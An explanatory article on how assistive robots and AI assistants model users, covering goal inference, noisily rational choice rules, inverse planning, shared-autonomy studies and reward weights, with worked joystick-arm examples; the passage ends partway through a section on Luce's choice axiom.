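# How robots and AI systems model their users: goals, noisy rationality, pairwise preferences and reward-free models

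## What a user model contains and two ways to check it

A user model is a system's representation of what a person wants and how they act on it. Robots that share control with a person need one, as do chatbots and other software assistants, because people seldom spell out everything they want done. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish two ways engineers use formal models of human decisions, which date back almost 300 years. A forward model predicts what a person will do from their goals and beliefs, while an inverse model infers those goals and beliefs from what the person did. An assistant usually needs both, because inferring a goal from an action requires some account of how a person with that goal would act.

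In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), ten people used two joysticks to steer a robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. Shared autonomy splits control of a robot between a person's commands and the robot's own assistance. Steering an arm by joystick alone is tedious, so the software added movements of its own. To add useful ones, it had to estimate which object the person was reaching for, because nobody told it. It kept a probability for each object and revised these after every joystick input. When the hand was directly between two objects, no movement helped with both, so the software added little. When moving forward would bring the hand closer to both, it moved forward before either object had become clearly more probable.

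Much the same is true of a chatbot. Suppose a user pastes in some code and types "fix this". They may want a bug removed, faster code, or an explanation of what went wrong. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that the dominant way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does little to keep a chatbot uncertain about what the user wants. In RLHF, developers train a system to produce replies that human annotators prefer. The annotators judge one reply at a time, and training for a high rating on each reply discourages clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an alternative in which the system trains on conversations with a simulated user whose task it cannot see. They have not built this for chatbots. For coding, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

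### The basic terms

A user steers a robot arm with a joystick. A mug is 10 steps to the left of the gripper and a glass is 10 steps to the right. Each push moves the gripper one step, and each step adds a penalty of 1.

The vocabulary for such situations comes from reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it in full. A state describes the situation, here the position of the gripper. An action is something the user can do in that state, here a push to the left or right. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is the number assigned to a single step, here −1, and the return is the sum of rewards along a sequence of actions, so ten pushes straight to the mug have a return of −10. (Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the arm example omits.) The value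 of an action is the return the user can expect by taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Giving every step the same penalty is a common simplification. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) also uses a reward of −1 per action when it reconstructs earlier models of goal inference.

Three more terms describe how a system learns about the user. The prior is the probability the system gives each hypothesis before the user acts. Designers often start with equal probabilities, though *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives nearer goals a higher prior. If the mug and the glass are both 10 steps away, either approach gives each a prior of 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the observed action if a given hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability the system should give each hypothesis after seeing the action. The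 system calculates it by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines these pieces in what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. Only the person knows it at first, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does.

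### What the user is after, how they choose, and what the system observes

A user model must include assumptions about what the user wants, how those wants lead to actions, and what the system can observe. Designers can vary each assumption separately.

A user model may represent what the user wants as a goal, which is a state the user is trying to bring about, such as the mug being in the gripper. It may instead use a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action so that the system can rank outcomes and trade them off. The difference matters in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The mixed batch is always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ exceeds 5/9. A robot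 that knows only that the person prefers paperclips cannot tell which of these two batches is better, because that depends on how strong the preference is.

A reward function can express a goal. For example, a penalty of 1 per step until the gripper holds the mug expresses the goal of holding the mug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the hidden goal as a special case of the hidden reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues also express a goal through rewards in their Minecraft assistant. The goal is the blueprint of a house, one of more than 10^400 possible structures, and each correctly placed or removed block earns a reward of 1.

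A user model can also leave out the user's goal. As a comparison for their assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a builder's next action from input that excluded the blueprint. The network learned a lot about how houses usually take shape, but it contains no explicit goal or reward function.

The choice rule describes how a user chooses actions based on what they want. A strict rule assumes the user always takes the best action. A noisily rational (or Boltzmann) rule makes better actions exponentially more likely, but never certain. A designer can also learn the rule from records of what people did, without assuming that they pick good actions at all.

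Observations of a user can include what they do, which options they prefer when asked, and what they say. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one noisily rational rule can cover all of these, provided the designer specifies which options the person was choosing from and which robot behaviour each option stands for. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off counts as a comparison in which the person preferred the robot stopping there to it carrying on.

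The set of options also limits what an observation can reveal. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes that end at the same place, one of them over the rug, their answer gives information only about the rug. A full demonstration also gives information about the destination, because the person could have gone somewhere else. But nobody shows the person a list of options in a demonstration, so the designer has to guess what the options were and may guess wrong.

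A system often needs to consider a person's actions to understand their words. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) study a puzzle in which a person trying to reach a gem asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. A system that only matches words to objects could fetch any of them. Their system, CLIPS, combines the request with the person's movements so far to estimate which gem the person is trying to reach, then fetches the key that fits their plan for reaching it.

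Both CLIPS and the joystick arm of Javdani and colleagues exclude the assistant's own movements from the evidence about the user. If the arm's drift towards the canteen counted as evidence that the user wanted to go there, the software would assign more probability to whichever goal it already rated most likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar error with an assistant that has not moved yet. If it treated its own stillness as part of the person's plan, it would infer that the person had a goal they could reach without help.

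### Why intent and noisy rationality are not rivals

An intent model is a user model whose hidden variable is the user's goal, sometimes with the plan for reaching it. A model can be both an intent model and noisily rational, because "intent" describes what the user wants and "noisily rational" describes how they choose.

In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) present BRACE, a system that helps a person steer a cursor or a robot arm. In one example, a user with a motor impairment may be reaching for a large water glass or a small pill bottle. The hidden variable is the goal. The likelihood is noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an input falls exponentially with its distance from the best input for that goal. The researchers measure this distance by the angle of the input (weight 0.7) and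 its strength (weight 0.3), and multiply the result by a rationality coefficient β.

Most intent models seem to follow this pattern. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* calls the Boltzmann rule "a widely used choice" in inverse planning, which covers methods that infer people's goals by finding plans that would explain their actions. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) says planning-based methods routinely assume that people are at least approximately rational. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) report the same practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but object to it because people differ from one another, respond to context and change over time. These researchers are describing their own fields, and none gives a count of the models that follow the pattern, but the 2015 joystick arm, CLIPS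 and BRACE all do.

Modeling the user's actions as noisy lets the system recover from the user's mistakes. If the user's hand slips on the joystick, the probability of the right object falls, but later pushes can raise it again. Some older methods of goal recognition only accept or reject a goal based on whether it is consistent with the observed actions, so a single slip can rule out the right object.

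Designers can still keep the goal and replace the rule. *GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be clumsy or biased, and then checks which policy best explains a new sequence of actions. When behaviour departed systematically from the ideal, the F1 score, a measure of recognition accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by more than 0.5. It rose by about 0.1 to 0.3 when behaviour was suboptimal, and the method was only competitive with other methods when behaviour was fully optimal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) instead gives each goal several policies, because people can reach the same goal in different ways. The likelihood of an action given a goal is then its average probability across those policies.

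| User model | What the user is after | Choice rule | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | A goal (an object on the table) | Noisily rational | Joystick inputs |
| Farhadi and colleagues | A goal | Noisily rational, with β | Direction and strength of inputs |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | A goal | Noisily rational, with β | Actions and instructions |
| Elhadad and Meneguzzi | A goal | Learned from demonstrations, one policy per goal | Actions |
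| Standard RLHF, as described by Kaufmann and colleagues | A reward function | Bradley–Terry formula | Comparisons between two options |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, network without the blueprint | Nothing stated | Learned by imitation | Actions |

### The choice rule in numbers

The noisily rational rule, which has its roots in psychology and economics, is short:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". An action's probability is its exp(β × value) divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions. Many researchers call this rule a softmax. Jeon and colleagues state it for whole courses of action and note the single-action variant, which the arm example uses.

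Take a user who wants the mug. A push to the left costs 1 and leaves the gripper 9 steps away, so its value is −10. A push to the right also costs 1 but leaves the gripper 11 steps away, for a value of −12. The left push is worth 2 more. With β = 1, its probability is

exp(−10) / (exp(−10) + exp(−12)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

and the probability of a right push is about 0.12. Only the difference of 2 matters. If both values were higher by 100, the probabilities would be the same. The difference also stays at 2 as the gripper moves, as long as it has not arrived, because a wrong push always wastes one step and needs another to undo it.

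The rationality coefficient β, which designers set by hand or estimate from data, controls how reliably the user picks the better action. At β = 0 the actions' values have no effect, and each push has a probability of 0.5. At β = 3 the left push has a probability of about 0.998, and as β grows without limit the chance of an error approaches zero. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to pick the best action but does not itself model learning, so a low β does not describe a user who is still finding out what they like. To describe such a user, the paper also assumes that the person's estimate of the reward improves over time.

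The system can use the same numbers to infer the user's goal. Before the first push, it gives the mug and the glass a probability of 0.5 each. The user then pushes left, which has a likelihood of 0.88 if they want the mug and 0.12 if they want the glass, so the posterior probability of the mug is 0.88. If β were 0, the push would carry no information and the posterior would stay at 0.5. How much a system learns about the goal therefore depends on the choice rule, even when the goal is the only thing it is trying to learn.

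### Two checks: fitting and asking

A designer who has built a user model can check it against the user's behaviour or against the user's word.

Fitting means testing whether the model predicts held-out behaviour, which is behaviour that was not used to build it. A model that had memorised a record of pushes would predict that same record perfectly, so the test needs new behaviour. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average penalty over the actions people actually took. The penalty for each action is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that action. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it rises steeply as p approaches zero.

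Suppose the user who wants the mug makes ten pushes, nine to the left and one, by mistake, to the right. Under the model with β = 1, each left push costs −ln(0.88), or about 0.13, and the right push costs −ln(0.12), or about 2.13. The average is 0.33. Other models do worse on the same ten pushes:

| Model of the user | Penalty per left push | Penalty for the right push | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
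| Wants the mug, β = 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| Wants the mug, β = 3 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 0.60 |
| Pushes at random, β = 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wants the glass, β = 1 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 1.93 |

The model with β = 3 has the right goal and predicts nine out of ten pushes almost perfectly, but it scores only a little better than a coin toss because it assigned almost no probability to the one mistake. Cross-entropy tests the goal and the choice rule together, so a poor score alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

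With real people the gaps can be much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues scored several models on the recorded actions of people building houses in Minecraft. For people who built alone, a model trained with the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero to maximise reward had a cross-entropy of 6.85, while the best model trained by behaviour cloning (supervised learning on past actions) had 1.89. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the first model typically gave the action the person took a probability of about one in a thousand, and the second about one in seven. They tested the models trained on players' records by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

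Ho and Griffiths want a model of human decisions to be accurate and to generalise to settings where nobody has collected data, but held-out actions from the same task test only its accuracy. A good fit also doesn't establish what the user wants, because different wants can produce identical behaviour (the problem of identifiability).

Asking means telling the user what the model attributes to them and seeing whether they confirm it. With the arm, a screen could simply display "You are reaching for the mug", and the user could accept or correct it. Some parts of a model are harder to put into words. Few people could confirm that their β is 1, but they might have an opinion on whether about one push in eight goes the wrong way.

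In practice, researchers more often ask participants about the assistant than about its user model. Laidlaw and colleagues had participants rate each assistant's overall helpfulness on a 5-point scale. Their assistant averaged 3.1, one trained to imitate a human helper averaged 1.7, and an expert human averaged 4.0. They also asked whether the assistant had understood the participant's intentions, which is a closer check on the user model. Helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence because an assistant can understand a person well and still build slowly, or help without that understanding by doing things almost every user would welcome, such as digging the foundations.

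Users' answers can still reveal things that performance figures miss. In the joystick study, people finished faster and with less input under the new method than under an older one, which picked the most likely object and helped only in proportion to its confidence. Yet when Javdani and colleagues asked participants to rate their preference from 1 (the older method) to 7 (the new one), the average was 2.9. With ten participants, this lean towards the older method was not statistically significant, but the results also didn't support the hypothesis that people would prefer the faster method. Participants also felt more in control with the older method, and one disliked the sense that the arm had a mind of its own. The user model in that study counted only the distance to the object. It had no term for a wish to stay in control, and the software could not infer one from the joystick inputs.

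## The user as someone pursuing a goal

An intent model explains a person's actions by the goal they are trying to reach. If a user steers the gripper ten steps to the left, turns it and closes it, the single hypothesis that they want the mug accounts for all of those actions. Because a goal has a name, the system can also display "the mug" for the user to correct, and an engineer can look up the inferred goal later if the arm did something odd.

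Goals are especially useful when the scene changes. Suppose someone puts a box between the gripper and the mug. The user now has to steer around it, so their pushes no longer resemble yesterday's. A model that had only learned which way this user tends to push would need new records, whereas an intent model can keep the goal and work out a new route. One goal can also cover many ways of reaching it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) treats grasping a ball as one goal with 16 acceptable hand positions, so a user who changes their grip has not changed their goal.

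People can fail to reach a goal and still want it. Someone who locks themselves out of the house, for example, still wanted to get back in. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) argues that an assistant must understand how people routinely fail and not take a failure as evidence that the person never wanted the goal. Even 18-month-old infants seem to understand this, since they offer help to adults whose plans have gone wrong.

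### What an intention adds to belief and desire

A simple explanation of action needs only beliefs and desires. For example, a user reaches for a mug because they want a drink and believe the mug holds one. But if they believe a glass holds one too, and would be just as happy with it, their beliefs and desires don't determine which one they pick, even though people in this position do pick one.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a further state of mind, a commitment that settles what to do. Once the user intends to get the mug, they stop comparing it with the glass and start working out how to reach it. The intention rules out conflicting actions and stays in place unless the user finds a reason to reconsider.

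This stability makes a goal useful for prediction. Because the user has settled on either the mug or the glass, each push is evidence about all the pushes to come. If they chose again between the two at every step, the first push would be little help in predicting the tenth.

Bratman also held that people usually make partial plans and fill in the details as they go. The user may intend to get the mug before deciding whether to take it by the handle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' software represents such a partial plan alongside the person's goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same idea as its reason for letting the list of goals change during a conversation.

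Many intent models represent the user's commitment to a goal but not the possibility of reconsidering it. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays the same throughout the task. If the user makes five pushes towards the mug and then decides on the glass, such a model cannot represent the change of mind. The new pushes can only offset the old ones, so in the arm example it takes five pushes to the right before the two objects are equally probable again.

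### Inverse planning, step by step

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) that people use a form of inverse planning when they watch one another. The method has four steps, which the earlier calculation for the arm with β = 1 already followed:

1. **Goal prior.** The system lists the candidate goals and gives each a probability. The mug and the glass start at 0.5 each.
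2. **Planner.** For each goal, the system works out the value of every action.
3. **Likelihood.** The choice rule turns these values into probabilities, which for a left push are 0.88 under the mug and 0.12 under the glass.
4. **Posterior.** The system updates the prior, and after one left push the mug stands at 0.88.

That posterior becomes the prior for the next push. After a second left push, the mug's weight is 0.88 × 0.88 and the glass's is 0.12 × 0.12, which rescale to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. If the third push goes right, the mug's probability drops back to 0.88.

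The planner takes the most computation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* describes Baker and colleagues' approach as computing the expected future reward of every state in advance. This is easy for a gripper on a line, but a small maze with keys and doors has about 100,000 states, and a simulated attack on a set of computer servers can have around 10^30.

In 2009 and 2010, the planning researchers Ramírez and Geffner found a method that needs less computation. They gave each candidate goal to an ordinary planning program, which searches for a plan without evaluating every state, and they made longer plans exponentially less probable. If the observed actions fit a short plan for the mug but only a long detour for the glass, the mug becomes the more likely goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the likelihood assumes the person can still reach their goal, so the method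 cannot identify the goal of someone who has just made it impossible.

### People who plan only part of the way

In a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, a player walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A player who wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors, might pick up one key and set off, then realise they need another and walk back for it.

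An observer who knows the whole maze can see that the player should have collected both keys first. A user model that assumes perfect planning with noisy actions has to treat every step of the detour as a separate slip. With the arm's numbers, ten wrong steps in a row have a probability of 0.12^10, which is less than one in a billion. A more natural explanation is that the player made one mistake, stopping planning too early, and then carried out the resulting plan correctly.

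Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, models the player in this second way. It assumes that people plan for a while, follow the plan they have so far, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Each time the person plans, the model randomly draws a search budget, the largest number of states the person will consider before acting, from a distribution that makes very short and very long searches unlikely.

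The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each state s, A* adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the distance still to go, and the total is f(s). Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest total next. In SIPS the choice is random:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

A higher γ makes the search more erratic. The formula has the same form as the noisily rational rule, but it applies to what the person thinks about. The person then carries out the plan as intended.

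SIPS infers the goal with a particle filter. It keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the player moves, hypotheses that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it. SIPS extends a plan only when the player reaches its end, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every gem. Ten particles per goal were enough in the main accuracy tests.

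The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses Bayes' rule to infer a reward function from behaviour. Each candidate reward function gave a reward only for reaching one particular goal, so this baseline was also a form of inverse planning, with a perfect planner and noisy actions. The researchers tested an ordinary version, which calculated values by sampling states at random, and an oracle version, which was given in advance the states the player would visit and concentrated on those. Nobody could use the oracle in real time, but its results show how well the noisy-action model performs when it is not limited by computation.

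This table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first, halfway through the sequence of actions:

| Task | Candidate goals | SIPS | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary baseline did no better than guessing in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, because its calculations had not converged. SIPS was also much faster in the maze, averaging 0.86 seconds per step compared with the baseline's 154. But these gains come from needing less computation and don't show that SIPS is a better model of how people act. The oracle is a fairer comparison for judging that, and it did about as well as SIPS. Three quarters of the way through, the oracle was ahead in all four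 tasks.

The test data also favoured SIPS, because its own model of a player had generated the imperfect sequences. The researchers therefore tested it on sequences from five people, who each produced up to 30 for each of two tasks.

Three quarters of the way through each sequence, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in Block Words. Both rates are well above chance, but the sample was small, with 30 sequences from each of five people.

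The advantage of modelling limited planning is clearer in a comparison with human observers. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten sequences from the maze, six of them flawed or failed, and judged which gem the player wanted. Across all the sequences, SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for the oracle baseline. When the player turned back for the second key, both the human judgements and SIPS's probabilities shifted towards the blue gem. The oracle's probability for the yellow gem stayed high because, under its model of noisy actions, a player who wants that gem might well undo earlier steps.

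A larger follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, found the same pattern for failed plans. In one sequence, the player wants the red gem but wastes a key on the first door, which puts the gem permanently out of reach. The 18 observers in the analysis recognised the goal as soon as that door opened. At that point, the noisy-action model instead lowered the red gem's probability and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key. The full model, which allows for both short-sighted plans and slips, correlated at 0.87 with the observers' judgements over 16 sequences. When the only mistakes were slips, such as a few false steps, the noisy-action model did slightly better. It therefore seems that a user model should account for both kinds of error.

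These correlations measure how closely a program's guesses match those of human onlookers. Onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants, so a high correlation is weaker evidence about the player's mind than a correct guess of the player's goal.

### From a goal posterior to useful help

Under the older approach to shared autonomy, an assistant assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals and helps only once it is confident in a single one, which can take a long time. In a later experiment by Javdani and colleagues, in which people steered a fork towards a bite of food, an assistant using this approach took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence threshold for helping, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

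The alternative is to choose the movement that is best on average over all the goals. Working this out exactly is intractable, because the assistant would have to consider everything it might later learn about the user. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the true goal will become known right after the next movement:

Q(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

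Here P(g) is the posterior probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the total cost of making movement a now and then finishing the task as well as possible for that goal. The assistant picks the movement with the lowest Q(a).

In the arm example, the user's first left push leaves the gripper 9 steps from the mug and 11 from the glass. The mug now has a 0.88 probability of being the goal, and the glass 0.12. If the software adds a step to the left, the distances become 8 and 12, and the expected distance is 0.88 × 8 + 0.12 × 12, or about 8.5. A step to the right would make the expected distance 10, and staying still would leave it at about 9.2, so the software moves the gripper left.

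The approximation assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, so the assistant never moves just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable for a joystick, since the user supplies new information all the time and would probably be frustrated if the robot kept testing them. The approximation would suit a chatbot less well, because a clarifying question can prevent a lot of wasted work.

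#### The grasping study

The ten participants in the 2015 joystick study all had some experience with robotics. After a practice session, each picked up every object once with hindsight optimisation and once with the older method. Half used hindsight optimisation first and half used the older method first, and they knew the two only as "method1" and "method2". Both methods used the same goal predictions, so the comparison isolates how the software acted on those predictions.

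The savings in time (p = 0.006) and joystick input (p = 0.021) were statistically significant, but participants did not rate the new method higher. Asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, they gave the older method 4.9 on average and the new one 4.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with the older method (p = 0.007), according to the 2017 analysis by Javdani and colleagues.

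The joystick recordings suggest a reason for the split. Some participants who liked the new method let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the older one often pushed against the arm. In one such case, the researchers calculated what the arm would have done if it had known the goal for certain, and the user would still have been pushing against it. The software could have the right goal and still move the arm in a way the user didn't want. To respect users' preferences about how to reach a goal, a system has to represent them separately from the goal itself.

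#### The feeding study

People may mind losing control less when the task is harder. The 2017 paper tested this with a fork on a commercial assistive arm and three bites of food on a plate. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. The other 22 made five attempts with each of four methods: the joystick alone, the older method, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

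Participants got their chosen bite more often with hindsight optimisation than with the joystick alone (p = 0.021) or the older method (p = 0.0498, only just significant). This time they also preferred it. Several said the arm helped most early on, when it turned the fork and brought it close to all the bites, which was the slowest part to do by hand. However, the participants were able-bodied, and people who depend on such an arm every day may weigh speed against control differently.

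### When the true goal is not on the list

All of this assumes that the user's goal is among the candidates. Suppose the user wants a spoon just beyond the mug, but the system's list contains only the mug and the glass. Two pushes to the left still raise the mug's probability to 0.98. The probabilities across the list must add up to 1, so evidence against the glass counts in favour of the mug even when the user wants neither. The system becomes confident in the wrong goal, and the error can't be detected from the posterior.

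The most serious objection to intent models is that they assume a short, fixed list of goals, when people can want almost anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as a limitation of SIPS. They also note that SIPS treats every goal as final, although people often pursue one thing for the sake of another. Some goals form a continuous range instead of a list, such as the places on a table where a user could put down a cup.

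One response is to stop inferring the person's goal and help in ways that would be useful for most goals, for instance by increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. Other researchers still model goals but have looked for ways to generate the list of possible goals during the interaction.

#### Proposing goals from what the person has done

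A very long list would cover more goals, but the computation needed for inverse planning grows in proportion to the list's length. People don't seem to work through such a list. When a friend walks into the kitchen, we immediately think of a snack or a cup of tea. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a model that works similarly. It proposes a few goals that fit what the person has already achieved, then uses inverse planning to discard those that would make the person's actions irrational.

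One test of this method used Block Words, a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Suppose the player has stacked "ink", which suggests "pink" to an observer, and then puts a T on top of the P block. "Pink" still fits the letters, but the player would have to remove the T to spell it, so inverse planning sharply lowers the probability that "pink" is the goal.

The experiment had 100 participants, who could guess any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which was between 145 and 807 words depending on the scenario. The researchers measured the overlap between each model's guesses and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model scored between 0.33 and 0.36. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. All the models fell short of the 0.44 overlap between two groups of people.

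The model matches human guesses only slightly better than exact inference does, and the researchers had tuned its settings to match those guesses. The savings in computation are more striking, since the best match came from a version that kept only two hypotheses at a time. But the model drew its proposals from statistics about which letters follow one another in English, and a kitchen or a half-written program has no equally simple source of proposals.

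#### Goals written as sentences

Large language models can supply suggestions for a much wider range of situations. Ma and colleagues use one to maintain a list of goals in ordinary language. They start from the assistance game and replace its fixed hidden preference with a set of goals that can grow and shrink. The reward is the number of active goals the assistant satisfies. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and then add "no dairy" when the assistant asks. The user may not have had some of these goals at the start.

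The system GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue") proposes sets of goals after each round of conversation, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. In one version, a language model compares the sets two at a time and picks the more likely one given the conversation. A set earns two points for each win, and each defeat counts against it, with smaller adjustments for ties. GOOD uses the resulting win rate as its estimate of how likely the set is. It acts on sets with a high and stable win rate, and may talk to the user further about the others.

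A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions, with the possible answers as candidate goals. When the list was certain to include the correct answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking the model directly succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, and the other methods scored 27% to 37%. This suggests that good ranking helps little if the right candidate isn't on the list, though the exact figures may not carry over to users' goals because these were quiz questions.

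Ma and colleagues also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation history or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human ratings of actions correlated with the automatic scores at 0.99 for part of the grocery domain and 0.85 for part of the robot domain. The study gives some evidence that an explicit list of goals helps an assistant, but it had no real users who could say whether the list was right.

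#### A changing list for a robot arm

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to joystick control and applies the same idea there. The system is a particle filter in which each particle is a goal, such as "open the oven". A language model reads a description of the scene and the goals the user has already completed or rejected, then proposes what the user might want next. Once the oven is open, for instance, it can propose "put food in the oven".

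The system asks for many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it estimates the chance that another proposal would repeat one it already has:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once) / (total proposals)

With 20 proposals and one goal that appears only once, coverage is 0.95, and the system stops there. Goals start with a higher probability if the language model proposed them more often. The system then updates these probabilities from the user's joystick movements, using a noisily rational rule that favours goals whose planned movement points in the same direction as the user's.

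Several safeguards limit the damage from a wrong list. The system caps each goal's probability at 0.95. It helps only when one goal's probability is above 0.8, and the robot's movement then makes up only 10% of the combined command. If the user's movement points away from what every listed goal would require, the system returns full control to the user. The language model also receives this as feedback for its next round of proposals.

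Twelve people used the arm for tabletop tasks in three scenes, with a 90-second limit for each task. They compared the new system with plain joystick control and two recent alternatives, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS combines the user's movements with those of a pretrained robot model, and participants told it their goal out loud. CASPER infers the goal with a vision-language model and carries out the task by itself. In the two scenes where the robot already had suitable skills, the new system succeeded more often and took less time than either SAPS or CASPER. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred it overall. Several complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with the wrong goal.

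The gain over the plain joystick was smaller. Success rates and completion times were similar, but people spent less of that time steering. In the third scene, where the robot started without any relevant skills, the success rate reached 100% by the third attempt, compared with roughly 67% for SAPS. Fu and colleagues attribute this to skills the system wrote from the users' own demonstrations, but participants also had three attempts to improve.

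The coverage formula measures whether the language model has stopped producing new suggestions, which is different from whether those suggestions include what the user wants. The direction check detects some cases where the user's goal is missing from the list. If the user wants a spoon on the far side of the table from everything on the list, their movements will point away from every candidate and the robot will not intervene. If the spoon is just beyond the mug, the movements towards both look the same, and the robot will help the user towards the mug until they start to steer past it.

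## The user as a noisy maximiser of reward

Suppose the gripper is already holding the mug, which is full of coffee, and the user wants to bring it to the edge of the table. They can move it quickly, in 10 steps, and spill about four drops, or gently, in 16 steps, and spill about one. Both routes reach the goal, so the arm can't use the goal alone to decide which one to help with, but it can use a reward function. If the reward function subtracts 1 for each step and w for each drop, the quick route has a return of −10 − 4w and the gentle one −16 − w, so the gentle route is better if w is greater than 2. The weight w is the number of extra steps the user would accept to save one drop of coffee, and an assistant can try to learn it.

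Designers find such weights hard to set by hand. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that must balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and from a table. Raising the weight on efficiency may smooth the motion in one scene and bring the arm too close to the person in another. In their case study, a designer's first guess at the weights worked in two training scenes, but so did many other weightings, some of which produced very different motions in two test scenes. The person then improved one of the robot's trajectories and chose between two others. After that, every remaining weighting gave the right motion in all four scenes. The other main attraction of reward functions is that several kinds of feedback can narrow down the same few weights, as this case study shows, although it assumed a person who makes no mistakes.

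### Where the exponential comes from

The noisily rational rule makes an option's probability proportional to exp(β × value). Many other rules also favour better options, such as one where the user picks the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Two separate arguments lead to the exponential form.

#### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. If someone is three times as likely to choose tea as coffee, that ratio should stay the same when juice is also offered. The 90% rule breaks this axiom, because if juice is the best option, tea and coffee become equally likely.

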